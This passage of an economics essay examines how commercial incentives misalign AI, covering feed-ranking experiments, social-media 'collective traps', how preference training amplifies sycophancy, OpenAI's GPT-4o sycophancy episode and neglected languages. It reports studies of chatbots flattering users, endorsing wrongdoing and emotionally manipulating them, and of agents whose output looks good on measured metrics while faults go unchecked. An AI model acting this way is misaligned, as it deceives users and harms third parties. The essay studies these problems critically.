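Catalini and colleagues extend the reasoning to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In their model, the cost of having agents do work falls quickly, while checking the work still takes human time. Suppose each task has a one-in-ten chance of a fault that does $500 of damage, $100 of it to the company using the agent. A $30 check would catch the fault. The company skips the check because it would prevent an average of only $10 in losses to the company, even though it would prevent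 an average of $50 in losses to society as a whole.

Catalini and colleagues call the result a "Trojan Horse" externality. The agents' output looks good on whatever the company measures, while damage builds up unnoticed. Using a second AI system as the checker would be cheaper, but they warn that it may miss the same errors as the first. They also describe a "missing junior loop", in which companies that automate entry-level work stop training the people who would later have become expert checkers. This resembles the copying problem, since a company that pays to train a junior may lose her to a rival.

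Unchecked work could spread in this way, but the argument includes no measurement of whether it has. The argument is weakest where a computer can reliably check the work, such as by running a good set of tests on a program, and where the buyer bears the loss. Catalini and colleagues themselves note that the first AI products to sell widely produced things people could check in seconds, such as chat replies, images and short pieces of code. Buyers evidently care about faults that they can see and that will affect them.

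### What experiments on feeds have found

Researchers have measured some effects of recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media. The platform sells advertising, users get entertainment without paying, and other citizens may be harmed if the feed makes users more hostile.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 users of Twitter, now X, in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each user, they collected the first ten posts Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked posts by how likely the user was to engage with them, such as by replying, sharing or lingering. The users then rated all the posts in random order.

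Posts chosen by Twitter's algorithm expressed more anger than the most recent posts, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings typically vary). They also contained more partisan hostility (0.24) and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (0.17). Participants liked the algorithm's choices very slightly better overall (0.06) but liked its political posts less (0.18). Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. Stanford (2026) describes a similar pattern in a newer study of X, where the feed moved further from what users said they valued as the algorithm got better at reading their behaviour.

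So far this is mainly a failure to serve users. But Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the posts that participants said they wanted to see. It was less angry than the algorithm's feed and contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but attacks on the other side remained about as common. A platform that gave users what they asked for might therefore still impose an external cost on the people under attack, who do not choose the feed. However, the study had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, and a platform with millions might find civil posts from opponents that users would welcome.

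*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that changed people's feeds. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds as they browsed. A language model flagged posts that combined several kinds of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitude. After three days without changes, the extension moved these posts down in some people's feeds and added them to other people's feeds for a week, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

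People who saw fewer of these hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than their control group, on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Time spent, likes and shares did not change significantly. The share of posts that people liked fell from 4.96% to 4.15% when hostile posts were moved down. That difference could be chance in a sample of this size, but it would matter to a platform if it were real.

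A larger trial gives a better idea of the commercial cost. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives for six months around the 2024 US election. The alternatives promoted material such as constructive posts, reliable news, and posts likely to interest supporters of both parties. On average, they narrowed the gap between users' feelings towards the two parties by 1.5 degrees. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that what is good for society need not always be bad for business.

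The effort model suggests why platforms have not already made this change. A platform that gains nothing from reducing hostility will put no effort into it, however little it costs. Users may not push for the change either, since those with altered feeds reported slightly worse experiences.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to keep either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithm raised engagement and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but did not detectably change hostility between parties. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram had found no political effects from switching the algorithm off.

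These results are compatible because Piccardi and colleagues removed about 90% of one kind of post, a much more targeted change than replacing one whole feed with another. There is good evidence that engagement ranking favours angry material, at least on Twitter in 2023, but only weak evidence that it makes people lastingly more hostile. The experiments measured users' own attitudes, and any harm to other people is inferred from those attitudes. Stray and colleagues found no significant change in support for partisan violence.

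The shift in opinion is not a clear case of social misalignment under Korinek and Balwit's definition, because society does not agree on whether a move to the right is a harm. Its persistence is more relevant to the market-failure argument. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching the algorithm off did not reverse its effects, partly because users kept following the political activists it had introduced them to. Correcting a system after release may therefore not undo its earlier effects.

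### Products that people use but would rather not exist

Heavy use normally suggests that a product makes its users better off. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) shows how people can use a product heavily even though its existence makes them worse off. Suppose a student's well-being is 10 if a platform does not exist. Once all her friends have joined, it is 4 if she stays out and 6 if she joins. She joins, and the platform appears to be worth 2 to her, although its existence has lowered her well-being by 4.

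The researchers tested the idea on more than 1,000 American college students. They asked each student how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, and how much they would pay or have to be paid if everyone taking part at their university gave it up together. Students had a chance of receiving a real offer, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. The table uses the averages in the team's later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026).

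| Who gives up the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The user alone | User needs $55 | User needs $47 |
| The user, while others are also asked to | User needs $39 | User needs $37 |
| Everyone taking part, as valued by users | User would pay $24 | User would pay $6 |
| Everyone taking part, as valued by users and non-users | Student would pay $43 | Student would pay $9 |

The last two rows reverse the conclusion that the platforms create value, which is what a standard estimate of consumer benefit, based on the first row, would show. Students who used a platform but wanted it gone most often gave fear of missing out as their reason for using it. Only 5% of students wanted a world without a maps app, which the researchers included for comparison, against 57% for TikTok and 58% for Instagram.

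The trap also gives companies an incentive to make people who don't join worse off. In the example, a platform that lowered the student's well-being off the platform from 4 to 2 would double her apparent gain from joining, without improving anything. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that people without accounts can't see comments on TikTok or full threads on X.

These results call for caution because college students may fear missing out more than older people do, and the averages hide many users who are glad the platforms exist. The two ways of asking also gave different results. On the money measure, 60% of TikTok users would be better off without it on campus, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, the figures were 46% and 57%. Some of the researchers have also founded a company that organises collective breaks from social media. The experiment is still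 strong evidence against the assumption that people who keep using a product must be glad it exists.

### From feeds to chat assistants and agents

The feed experiments are better evidence for the mechanism than for its size in other products. A chat assistant answers requests, whereas a feed selects from other people's posts. Many assistant developers also earn money from subscriptions, so an extra hour of conversation can cost them more than it brings in. A developer that relied on advertising would have incentives closer to those of a feed's operator.

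Traps could also arise with assistants, though probably for different reasons. If most applicants use AI to write longer and more polished cover letters, an applicant who doesn't may look careless. Everyone then spends more effort, employers learn less from each letter, and the applicants might all prefer that nobody used the tool. This is an extrapolation, and the figures for TikTok don't show how common such cases are.

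Agents can harm third parties more directly than feeds can, since feeds affect third parties mostly by changing what users think and do. An agent can send messages, place orders or negotiate with people who never agreed to deal with it, and it can waste their time in the process. Such harm may be easier to trace than polarisation when one agent causes it, but harder when thousands of agents each cause a little.

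### Benefits that developers cannot charge for

External effects can also be good, so the market may supply too little useful AI. Suppose e is effort on a tool for finding new antibiotics, and the tool slows the spread of infection among people who never buy the drugs. With the same formulas as before, the developer again stops at e = 4, when e = 16 would be best for society. A general tax on AI would make this shortfall worse.

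The objection is sound, but it does not show that developers spend too little overall. Some of a developer's revenue comes at its rivals' expense. If a company spends $10 million to earn an extra $12 million, and $9 million of that comes from its rivals' profits, the industry gains only $3 million from the $10 million spent. The spending is wasteful unless customers or outsiders gain at least $7 million. The market could easily produce too few antibiotic tools and too many nearly identical chatbots.

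A single product can also have both good and bad external effects. Each new user of a social network makes it more valuable to other users and makes staying out more unpleasant. Bursztyn and colleagues think a modest tax might help the students they studied overall, but it would hurt those who kept using the platform and benefited from its size. They see a stronger case for regulating the features that make staying out unpleasant. By the same reasoning, paying for the antibiotic tool and charging for leaks of private data would be better than taxing or subsidising AI as a whole.

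## When users reward behaviour that harms them or others

Users may reward an AI system for sycophancy, which means agreeing with them or flattering them more than the facts justify. This can harm the users themselves or other people. If an assistant praises a weak business plan, its user may lose her savings. Economists call this an internality, a harm that a person's choice causes that same person later. If the assistant assures her that she was right to shout at her brother, the part of the harm that falls on him is an externality.

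Harm to others is an externality, which the market-failure argument already covers. Harm to the users themselves, an internality, weakens the reply that companies profit by serving their customers well, because a company can also profit from choices its customers will regret.

### How approval enters a model

Preference training usually has two steps. In the first, the developer uses people's comparisons to fit a reward function r that scores each answer. The usual formula for the chance that people prefer answer a to answer b is

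P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The developer uses this model, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, to find the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. Suppose two answers are equally accurate and clear, but one flatters the user and people choose it 60% of the time. The flattering answer then gets a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, even though nobody asked for flattery and the people comparing the answers may not know that they favour it.

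*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the second step of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the developer adjusts the model to earn a high reward while limiting how far it drifts from its starting point. A number β sets the strength of that limit. The best solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The table shows how often the model flatters if people prefer flattery 60% of the time.

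| Limit on drift (β) | Model that flattered 50% of the time | Model that flattered 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 86% |

With a loose limit, a mild preference among raters becomes a nearly constant habit in the model.

Training can also reduce flattery. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises a result by Shapira and colleagues, who found that whether flattery grows or shrinks depends on how the starting model's answers are rewarded. Roughly, it grows if the answers that agree with the user score higher on average than those that don't.

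Suppose raters add 0.4 to an answer's score for agreeing with the user and subtract 1 for a factual error. If a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia, an answer that agrees scores 0.6 below one that corrects him, so training discourages it. If he asks whether he was right to skip his sister's wedding, raters have no clear error to penalise, so an answer that agrees scores 0.4 higher. Sycophancy should therefore be harder to remove from personal advice than from answers to factual questions.

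### Momentary choices and considered judgements

The formula treats each choice as evidence of which answer is better. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan question that assumption in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). They model a user with inconsistent preferences as having two minds, an impulsive one that wants the next item now and another that considers whether it is worth her time. A platform that measures only how long she stays cannot determine which one kept her there.

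The same problem arises with assistants. Suppose a user would value her conversations with three assistants as follows if she looked back a month later and compared them with what she would otherwise have done.

| Assistant | Conversations a month | Value of each | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 4 | $3 | $12 |
| Flattering | 10 | −$1 | −$10 |
| Excellent | 10 | $3 | $30 |

A developer that counts conversations would rate a flattering assistant as highly as an excellent one, and both above a blunt one. Asking users for their opinion a month later would distinguish the flattering assistant from the excellent one. Subscription renewals might too, because users have more time to reflect on whether to renew than on whether to send another message. Advertising rewards extra messages more directly than subscriptions do, which is why Goutbeek, in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*,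 objects to ads in ChatGPT.

Research on loneliness suggests that talking to an AI could help in the moment but do harm over a month. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, describes an experiment in which 15 minutes with the language model GPT-3 reduced loneliness about as much as 15 minutes with an anonymous stranger online. Watching YouTube or sitting alone with one's thoughts did not reduce it. But Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days. Compared with a control group that carried on as usual, they became lonelier and less satisfied with life, and ate more dinners alone.

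The two experiments differ too much to prove that early relief turns into later harm. Tappin also cites a week-long trial in which people assigned to talk to GPT-4 reported less loneliness on most days. The French participants talked to AI because researchers asked them to. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a study in which people spent five minutes with an AI chatbot or a human listener, sometimes against their stated choice. AI support had an advantage only when people had chosen it, but the experience shifted their preferences even when they hadn't. If use changes what people want, their later choices are also an imperfect guide to their welfare.

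### What flattery does to people in a quarrel

The most direct evidence on sycophancy comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The researchers tested 11 models, of which four were proprietary (from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) and seven had open weights. A language model then judged whether each reply that took a clear position endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

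| Material | Number of items | How often models endorsed the user |
|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 48% more than humans, who did so 39% of the time |
| Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 51% |
| Statements describing harmful acts, such as lying or forging a signature | 6,560 | 47% |

Overall, Cheng and colleagues report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This is the average of the three figures in the table, so it seems to mean 49 percentage points, a much larger gap than a 49% relative increase. The Reddit figure also depends on how the team chose the posts, because they took only posts that the community had condemned, which set the human rate at zero.

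The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, having published its plans in advance. In the first two, participants imagined being in the wrong in one of four disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. The first also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed that a person or an AI system had written it. In the third, participants had an eight-turn conversation with a flattering or a critical model about a conflict from their own lives.

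| Effect of flattering replies, compared with critical ones | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated author varied (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

In the real conflicts, these changes were about one point and half a point, respectively, on a seven-point scale. In letters to the other person in the dispute, about 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. This may be partly because flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

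Participants nevertheless preferred the flattering replies, rating them 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the source of these replies more and were 13% more likely to say they would return with similar questions. They thought less of replies they believed an AI system had written, but those replies influenced them just as much. Many described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair".

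This is close to what the market-failure argument predicts. The user gives a higher rating and the developer can expect the user to come back, but the other person in the quarrel doesn't get an apology. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

Their experiments cannot settle that, because they measured intentions right after a single exchange, with no price and no rival product. A person whose quarrels kept getting worse might eventually blame the assistant and stop using it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) observes that many companion apps have sessions as long as those of gaming platforms, yet lose many of their users in the long run. Some of those users may have learned that the app was bad for them, and others may just have got bored.

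The experiments also don't show whether people went on to repair fewer relationships. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in the preprint of the same title that they chose fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing participants, so flattery could have a larger or smaller effect on serious disputes. All participants were fluent English speakers in the United States, and people elsewhere may respond differently to blunt criticism.

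Tappin objects to the comparison. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told the critical model to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few people without a chatbot would turn to such a critic. They might ask a spouse or a friend, who could easily take their side more firmly than a chatbot would. The 49% figure, however, compares the models mostly with strangers on the internet. The researchers did not include a neutral condition, partly because people often read neutral replies as approval.

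Tappin is right that the study cannot show whether chatbots make people less willing to apologise overall. This objection matters less for the argument about incentives, because a developer has to choose between more and less flattering versions of its own product, and the experiments compare two such versions, though extreme ones.

### What people preferred in a blind comparison

Cheng and colleagues built a flattering model on purpose, but *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model on ordinary ratings also makes it more sycophantic. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries had rated answers from 21 models, and the team used those ratings to train a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. In 2025, 530 of the same people, from 52 countries, returned to talk to four models side by side without knowing which was which.

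The first was the original model. The second was trained further on everyone's pooled ratings, and the third was also trained to adapt to each person's own ratings. The fourth had no extra training but used a written description of the user, such as a summary of their past preferences.

The training used direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward function. It keeps the formula above but replaces r(a) with β log(π(a)/π₀(a)), where π(a) is the new model's probability of giving answer a and π₀(a) is the original model's. Training therefore raises a preferred answer's score by making that answer more probable.

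| Model | Chosen as best first answer | Rating compared with original (0–100 scale) | Weekly willingness to pay compared with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on personal ratings | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Original | 22.0% | – | – |
| Given a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Most of the improvement came from training on the pooled ratings. Personalising the training added about 1.5 points to the rating, and the extra 10 cents a week could be due to chance. Describing the user to the model made the results worse, largely because those answers were shorter. People preferred longer answers, and each additional 100 characters in the first answer raised the odds of choosing it by 57%. The trained models wrote more, and their advantage shrank considerably once the researchers controlled for length.

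Kirk and colleagues also had a language model score the answers on several traits from 1 to 10. Training raised sycophancy by 0.50 points, specificity by 0.46 and "relationship-seeking" by 0.63. Relationship-seeking includes claiming to share the user's experiences and presenting the model as a friend. All three traits predicted higher ratings, even after the researchers accounted for length and the other traits.

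Combining these figures gives a rough estimate of each trait's contribution. Each point on the specificity scale added about 4.9 rating points, so the increase of 0.46 added about 2.2. The same calculation gives 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. More than half of the gain linked to these three traits therefore came from specificity, which was probably useful. This makes the effect of the other two harder to detect, because a developer looking only at the overall rating would see a better product.

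The willingness-to-pay premium of $0.43 a week is about $22 a year, or $22 million for a million subscribers. But the bids were hypothetical, and people were bidding for everything that training had changed, including longer and more specific answers, so the study does not show what they would pay for flattery alone. Ratings also agreed poorly with behaviour, such as how much people wrote to each model. The same model came first on both kinds of measure only about 30% to 39% of the time, so a developer that trained for usage might build a different product from one that trained for ratings.

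The people who did this training worked mostly at universities and the UK's AI Security Institute, and weren't selling subscriptions. Training on raters' approval can therefore make a model more sycophantic even when its developers have no profit motive. Commercial incentives matter more later, when someone decides whether to remove a trait that customers like.

### The GPT-4o episode

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

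OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that the model's memory of past conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

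Changing the weights on the reward signals can reverse the direction of training, even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, while the signal from users scores it 2 points above. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.2 points higher.

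OpenAI's checks before release did not prevent the mistake. The new model generally did well in automated evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It has also said that it would treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release.

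These are the company's own accounts, and outsiders cannot check how much each change contributed. They do show that the company, guided by users' immediate approval, released a product that it then judged to be bad for them. It withdrew the product within days, though no law required it to.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed the older model for most users. Many protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI restored access within days. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the period. About 27% expressed an attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence of how common these feelings were among users.

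OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that the earlier protests had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered more warmth and more control over the model's style, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That could still be hundreds of thousands of people, since ChatGPT already had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. The share also understates how many people liked GPT-4o, because users had to choose it deliberately.

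The evidence that the protesters wanted flattery is weak. They wanted GPT-4o, but OpenAI had already withdrawn its most sycophantic version. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) studied 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found complaints about lost relationships, inadequate replacements and the way OpenAI made its decisions. Users also complain when other models are withdrawn. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports a similar reaction in November 2026 from people who considered GPT-5.6's replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior.

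The protests do show that a developer can lose goodwill by removing something users value, whatever its reasons. A company that made its assistant more honest could face the same reaction.

### Demand that people may be hiding

So far the worry has been that people overuse something that harms them, but shame could also keep them from using something that would benefit them. Ash, Capozza and Galletta (2026) tested this second possibility in *Demand for Conversational AI*. They described AI products to 1,989 people in the United States and asked how interested they were. The products varied in price, privacy and other features, and in purpose, which was administrative help, studying, wellness, friendship or romance.

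Practical uses attracted the most interest and romance the least. Making a product free raised interest sharply, but less so for friendship and romance, which suggests that something other than price was putting people off. Participants also thought other people were more interested than they reported being themselves, especially in the least popular uses. Ash and colleagues interpret this gap as a sign of stigma, with people understating their own interest but revealing it in their guesses about others.

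Suppose a free romantic companion would be worth $5 a month to someone, but the embarrassment of using it would be as bad for him as losing $8. He declines, and a standard estimate would put the product's value to him below zero, although he would gain $5 without the stigma. Ash and colleagues find a similar reversal. When they correct their estimates, the benefit of a free romantic companion changes from negative to positive. They call this the mirror image of a collective trap, in which people use a product they would prefer did not exist.

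Other research also suggests that people hide this kind of use. One interviewee in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) was ashamed of talking to a bot instead of a real person, and another lied to artist friends about using AI. In a survey for *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), only 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "companion". Stigma might explain the difference, but someone can also use a chatbot mainly for work and still come to think of it as a friend.

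The study's main result could also mean that people simply overestimate how popular romance with AI is. In that case, their guesses are not evidence of their own wishes, and the correction overstates demand. Even if the correction is right, it measures what people want before they have spent months with a companion. The month-long French experiment suggests that people can want such a product without benefiting from it. The study is most useful as a warning against assuming that every market error leads to too much use.

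### Who should overrule a user's choice

Some GPT-4o users accused OpenAI of paternalism, which means interfering with people's choices for their own good. One post that Lai collected compared the company to a "tyrant parent" who snatches away a child's plate. Another user called choosing whom to talk to "a basic right". Wu describes a more intrusive practice, which the head of ChatGPT confirmed in September 2025. The system could override the user's choice of model when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics.

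The objection has merit because users know things about their lives that a developer does not. *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (姜, 2026) describes a restaurant owner in China who worked until nearly one in the morning and then talked to an AI companion she regarded as her partner. In July 2026, at least two platforms removed such companions on the day new national rules took effect. She lost hers in the middle of a conversation about dinner. She was an adult, and nothing in her story shows that she would have been better off without the companion.

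Companies may also have other reasons for decisions they present as good for users. Running an old model costs money, and OpenAI said retiring GPT-4o would let it concentrate on the models most people use. Retiring a model for those reasons is not paternalism, but they make it hard to tell how much weight the company gave to users' welfare.

The charge of paternalism doesn't apply to every restraint on flattery. The philosopher John Stuart Mill opposed forcing people to do what is good for them, but he accepted interference to prevent harm to others. If flattery makes a man less likely to apologise to his sister, her interests count as well as his. How far they justify interference depends on how serious the harm is, and friends who take his side may do the same harm, though nobody proposes to stop them.

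A developer also has to choose a default behaviour for its model. Training on quick ratings favours the choices people make in the moment, while asking them later would favour their considered judgement. Both methods influence users' preferences, but the second is easier to defend as respect for what users want. A developer could, for example, ask new users how much criticism they would like before they have a quarrel to discuss, and let them change the setting later. That would not protect the other person in the quarrel, since some users would choose to hear no criticism.

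The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because an assistant can be friendly without endorsing everything people do. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, replies that endorsed people's behaviour made them feel more in the right and less willing to repair the relationship, and the warmth of the reply made no significant difference. A developer could therefore offer the warmth that many GPT-4o users missed while training the model to mention the other person's side. However, the experiment used a single reply to an imagined dispute, and warmth could matter more over months of conversation.

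Some campaigners have asked for a different solution. 凤凰网's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a supporter of GPT-4o proposed that OpenAI release the trained model under a suitable licence, so that people could keep it without OpenAI having to run it. This would restore their choice and remove the running cost as a reason for withholding the model. But if someone later found a serious fault in it, OpenAI could not recall it the way it recalled the sycophantic update in April 2025.

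## Why small cultures and languages are underserved, and who pays instead

Serving one more language has a fixed cost, which a developer pays before anyone uses the result. The developer has to find or record text, pay native speakers to check it, write tests and correct the model, and this costs about as much for 50,000 speakers as for 50 million.

Suppose a language has 2 million speakers, a good assistant in that language would be worth $8 to each of them, and building it would cost $10 million. If the developer could capture only $3 of each speaker's $8, it would earn $6 million and so would not build the assistant, even though it would be worth $16 million to its users. In general, a developer serves a group only if N × m is greater than F, where N is the number of people, m is what the developer earns from each and F is the fixed cost. The product is worth making if N × v is greater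 than F, where v is its value to each person.

| Speakers | Developer's revenue | Value to speakers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $3 million | $8 million | Not built, and not worth its cost |
| 2 million | $6 million | $16 million | Not built, though worth its cost |
| 5 million | $15 million | $40 million | Built |

With these numbers, the market wrongly leaves out languages with 1.25 million to 3.33 million speakers. Leaving out a smaller language is efficient, so it counts as a failure only under the public-value version of the argument.

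The developer captures less than the full value because it cannot tell who would pay more. If the amounts speakers would pay are spread evenly between $0 and $16, the most profitable single price is $8. Half of them would pay it, for an average of $4 per speaker, and competition from free products could easily reduce that to $3.

Speakers' income matters as well as their number. *DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cebuano, Ilocano and Sundanese together have about 60 million speakers, but that none of the global tests of knowledge and reasoning it reviewed includes any of the three. If a developer could earn only 10 cents from each speaker, all 60 million would bring in $6 million, the same as 2 million speakers at $3 each.

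### What radio stations showed

Fixed costs make people depend on others who share their tastes. Waldfogel (1999), in *Preference Externalities*, documented this across 246 American radio markets. Markets with larger black populations had more stations aimed at black listeners, and a larger share of black people listened. A larger white population did not help black listeners and may have left them with less. Waldfogel links the pattern to sharp differences in the groups' listening tastes.

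A radio station for a small audience costs as much as any other but pleases fewer people, so a small group could have less choice even in an unbiased market. Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2014), in *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities*, therefore calculated how much a planner would have to value each group's listening for the existing mix of stations to be the best one. The planner would have to give white listeners two to three times the weight of black listeners, and non-Hispanic listeners 1.5 to 2 times the weight of Hispanic listeners. Berry and colleagues explain the difference between the two results by how much people listen to stations aimed at other groups. For instance, Hispanic people listened to stations aimed at the majority more than black people did.

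Second languages play a similar role for AI. A Wolof speaker who also reads French can use an assistant in French, so they lose less if developers ignore Wolof. But developers also gain less by adding Wolof. If half of the 2 million speakers in the first example already pay $3 for a version in another language, a version in their own language brings in only $3 million of new revenue.

AI has one advantage over local radio, because a developer can spread the fixed cost of serving a language over speakers in every country. Waldfogel expected satellite and the internet to bring a similar benefit to people whose tastes differ from their neighbours'.

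### Quality for the customer who might leave

A group that does get a product may still get a poor one. *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (Spence, 1975) traces this to pricing. A company that charges everyone the same price learns from it what an improvement is worth to its marginal customers, who would leave if the price rose, but not what it is worth to everyone else.

Suppose a million people subscribe to an assistant at $20 a year. Half would leave if the price went up at all, and the other half would pay up to $30. Improving the assistant's knowledge of regional history would cost $4 million, and would be worth $1 to each person in the first half and $10 to each in the second. The developer could then charge everyone $21 and earn $1 million more, or charge $40, keep only the second half, and earn the same $20 million as before. Neither price would recover the $4 million, so the developer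 doesn't make the improvement, even though its subscribers value it at $5.5 million in total.

Commercial incentives can also lead a developer to spend too much on a culture or language. If the customers most likely to leave cared most about regional history, the developer could spend more on it than the average subscriber thought worthwhile. A developer that has already signed up most of the English speakers it can hope for may find its next customer in Jakarta, and would then give Indonesian plenty of attention.

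Dall'Ara and Sartori (2026), in *Screening in digital monopolies*, extend this kind of analysis to products that a seller can copy or degrade for free once it has paid to develop the best version. The best quality for society is the level where the cost of a little more equals its average value across all buyers. The seller stops earlier, where that cost equals the share of buyers who get the top version multiplied by what the least keen of them would pay for a little more quality. In their illustrative example, the seller's top version has about 65% of the best quality for society, and the least keen 19% of buyers get something worse. The model treats quality as a single scale, so it can't show which languages or traditions would suffer.

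### The incentive account and the Norwegian robbers

In *Why AI Is WEIRD and Should Not Be This Way*, Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2024) apply similar reasoning to AI. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, a label psychologists coined for the narrow population behind many of their findings. The paper traces AI's skew towards this population partly to where the money comes from. In one of its invented cases, Maria, who runs a small start-up in Romania, could build an assistant for Eastern Europe, whose values she shares, or for the United States and Western Europe, where customers can pay more.

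They don't expect governments or foundations to reliably make up the difference. A government that spends on underrepresented communities may worry about falling behind countries that don't, and a foundation has to weigh AI against other needs. Companies may also underestimate the profits available in small communities. If so, part of the gap is a business mistake that a better-informed competitor could correct.

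"Commercial Incentives and Socially Misaligned AI" also identifies causes other than profit. Developers collect much of their data from the web, but 37% of the world's population has little or no internet access. One study found that 75% of the people labelling data on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, were in the United States. A charity that gathered its data from the same sources would have the same gaps.

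In *How Generative AI Endangers Cultural Narratives*, Jill Walker Rettberg describes what a small culture might lose. Children in Norway and Denmark have grown up since 1955 with Thorbjørn Egner's story of Cardamom Town, in which three hungry robbers steal food. The townspeople catch them and treat them kindly, and the robbers later save the town from a fire. Rettberg thinks the story supports Norway's preference for rehabilitating criminals, and fears that chatbots will crowd it out with American stories in which villains are punished. That would be an externality, because parents who ask a chatbot for a bedtime story don't consider its effect on the next generation's views on prisons.

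This is a prediction, however, and Rettberg's own experience was more mundane. Rettberg searched in Norwegian for how to install a tumble dryer and found instructions for gas dryers, which Norwegians don't use, apparently because the pages were machine translations. A trip to the hardware shop solved the problem. Norwegians are rich, so the episode suggests that spending power doesn't always protect a small language.

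### How well models work in different languages

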